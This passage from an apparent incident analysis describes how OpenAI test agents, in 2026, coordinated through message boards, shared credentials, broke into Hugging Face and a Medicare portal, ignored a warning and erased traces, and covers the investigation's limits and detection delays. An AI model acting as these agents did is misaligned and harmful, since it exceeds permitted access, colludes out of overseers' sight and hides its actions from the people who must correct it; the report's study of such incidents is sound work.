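Critics of the investigation said that OpenAI's access terms were too narrow. The period OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, left out the first message boards, which appeared during training in May, and the later part of the agents' break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and how they worked together. The investigators couldn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or how the company had handled its own inquiry.

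OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. They could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they wrote that it had not, except in the places marked in the text.

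OpenAI said it limited the excerpts to protect its intellectual property, since raw reasoning and details of the agents' budgets could reveal how it trains its models. Its own investigation was also still under way. The unreleased model was unavailable for queries, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query it either.

The investigators worried that a harsh process would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they acknowledged that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they stand by their conclusions.

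Within the agreed questions, the investigators' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample would have been a poor basis for estimating how many agents joined in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board. On that visit, the investigators discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of an agent's name.

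The criticism is therefore stronger about what the report omits than about what it covers. Readers can learn a lot from it about the agents but little about why OpenAI failed to stop them. The main source on that failure is OpenAI's own technical report, which the company prepared with outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* summarises it. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

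Outsiders could study part of the attack without OpenAI's permission because the agents had stored files and messages on public services. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-monitoring service catalogued 544 files in two public repositories and retrieved 510 of them. The uploads covered less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours. In September, researchers published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a larger reconstruction from public information, with a downloadable dataset. It reports that some agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove traces of their work.

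Public traces are a useful check on the companies' accounts, but they can't replace the transcripts because they include only what the agents happened to leave in the open. An agent that keeps everything on its operator's servers, as the invoice agent does, leaves no public traces.

### Having a log and reading it in time

Both companies had evidence of the attack before they understood it. At Hugging Face, several security systems produced alerts, but according to noze, nobody connected them during the attack, and the system didn't raise their priority as it should have. The busiest part of the attack fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

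OpenAI's warning signs began in May, when an agent left the first note asking others for help, within days of the start of a training run. The company found the messages in early July only because the agents' activity had caused an outage. It deleted the messages, fixed the flaw the agents had used and restarted the tests. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its researchers didn't grasp the wider implications of what they had found.

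A third case, in Australia, took longer still. OpenAI's agents accessed an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access.

| Event | When it happened | When a company found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents begin leaving one another messages | May | OpenAI, early July | Seven to eight weeks |
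| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July | Two days |
| The same attack | 11 July | OpenAI recognises its own agents on 20 July | Nine days |
| Agents access the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | More than six weeks |

The Medicare case involved two delays. OpenAI didn't know about the access for at least 44 days, and reviewing its records earlier might have shortened that delay if the records were good enough. Once it found out, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 more days to tell the government. Better logs can't shorten this second delay, which depends on who has to report an incident and how soon. By comparison, Hugging Face published its first account three days after cutting off the intruders, when it still didn't know who they were.

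A company should therefore set a deadline for reading its logs as well as a period for keeping them. If the invoice company runs its reconciliation every morning, it can find the duplicate posting of invoice 23 before the payment leaves the bank. If it opens the log only when the supplier of invoice 31 complains, it may be able to explain the mistake, but it will be too late to prevent it.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

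A case report can establish that something is possible. After July 2026, nobody can reasonably assume that agents running in separate sandboxes will stay separate, or that an agent's transcript is always a true record of its tool calls. A detailed case report can also reveal causes. Investigators could trace individual agents from an impossible task to the message board and then to the attack, which a count of failures would not have shown.

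About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These figures don't give a reliable rate, because the exact number launched isn't public and the agents weren't independent. One agent set up the board, another posted working credentials, and hundreds joined after reading about a successful step. If the first agent had never created the board, the number of attackers might have been close to zero. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack took part, but that percentage covers only agents that had already found the board.

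The test was also unusual. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved by the permitted method. Neither condition applies to an agent posting invoices, although an unreadable scan could make one of its tasks impossible.

Adding up published cases wouldn't give a rate either, because the total depends on how many companies search their logs and what they choose to disclose, and nobody knows how many runs had no incident. Anthropic searched a known number of test runs, but all six of the runs it found came from misconfigured tests, so the result is of little use for estimating how often agents fail in ordinary work. To estimate how often its own agent fails, a company has to choose a set of nights before it knows how they went, check every one against the ledger and count the failures.
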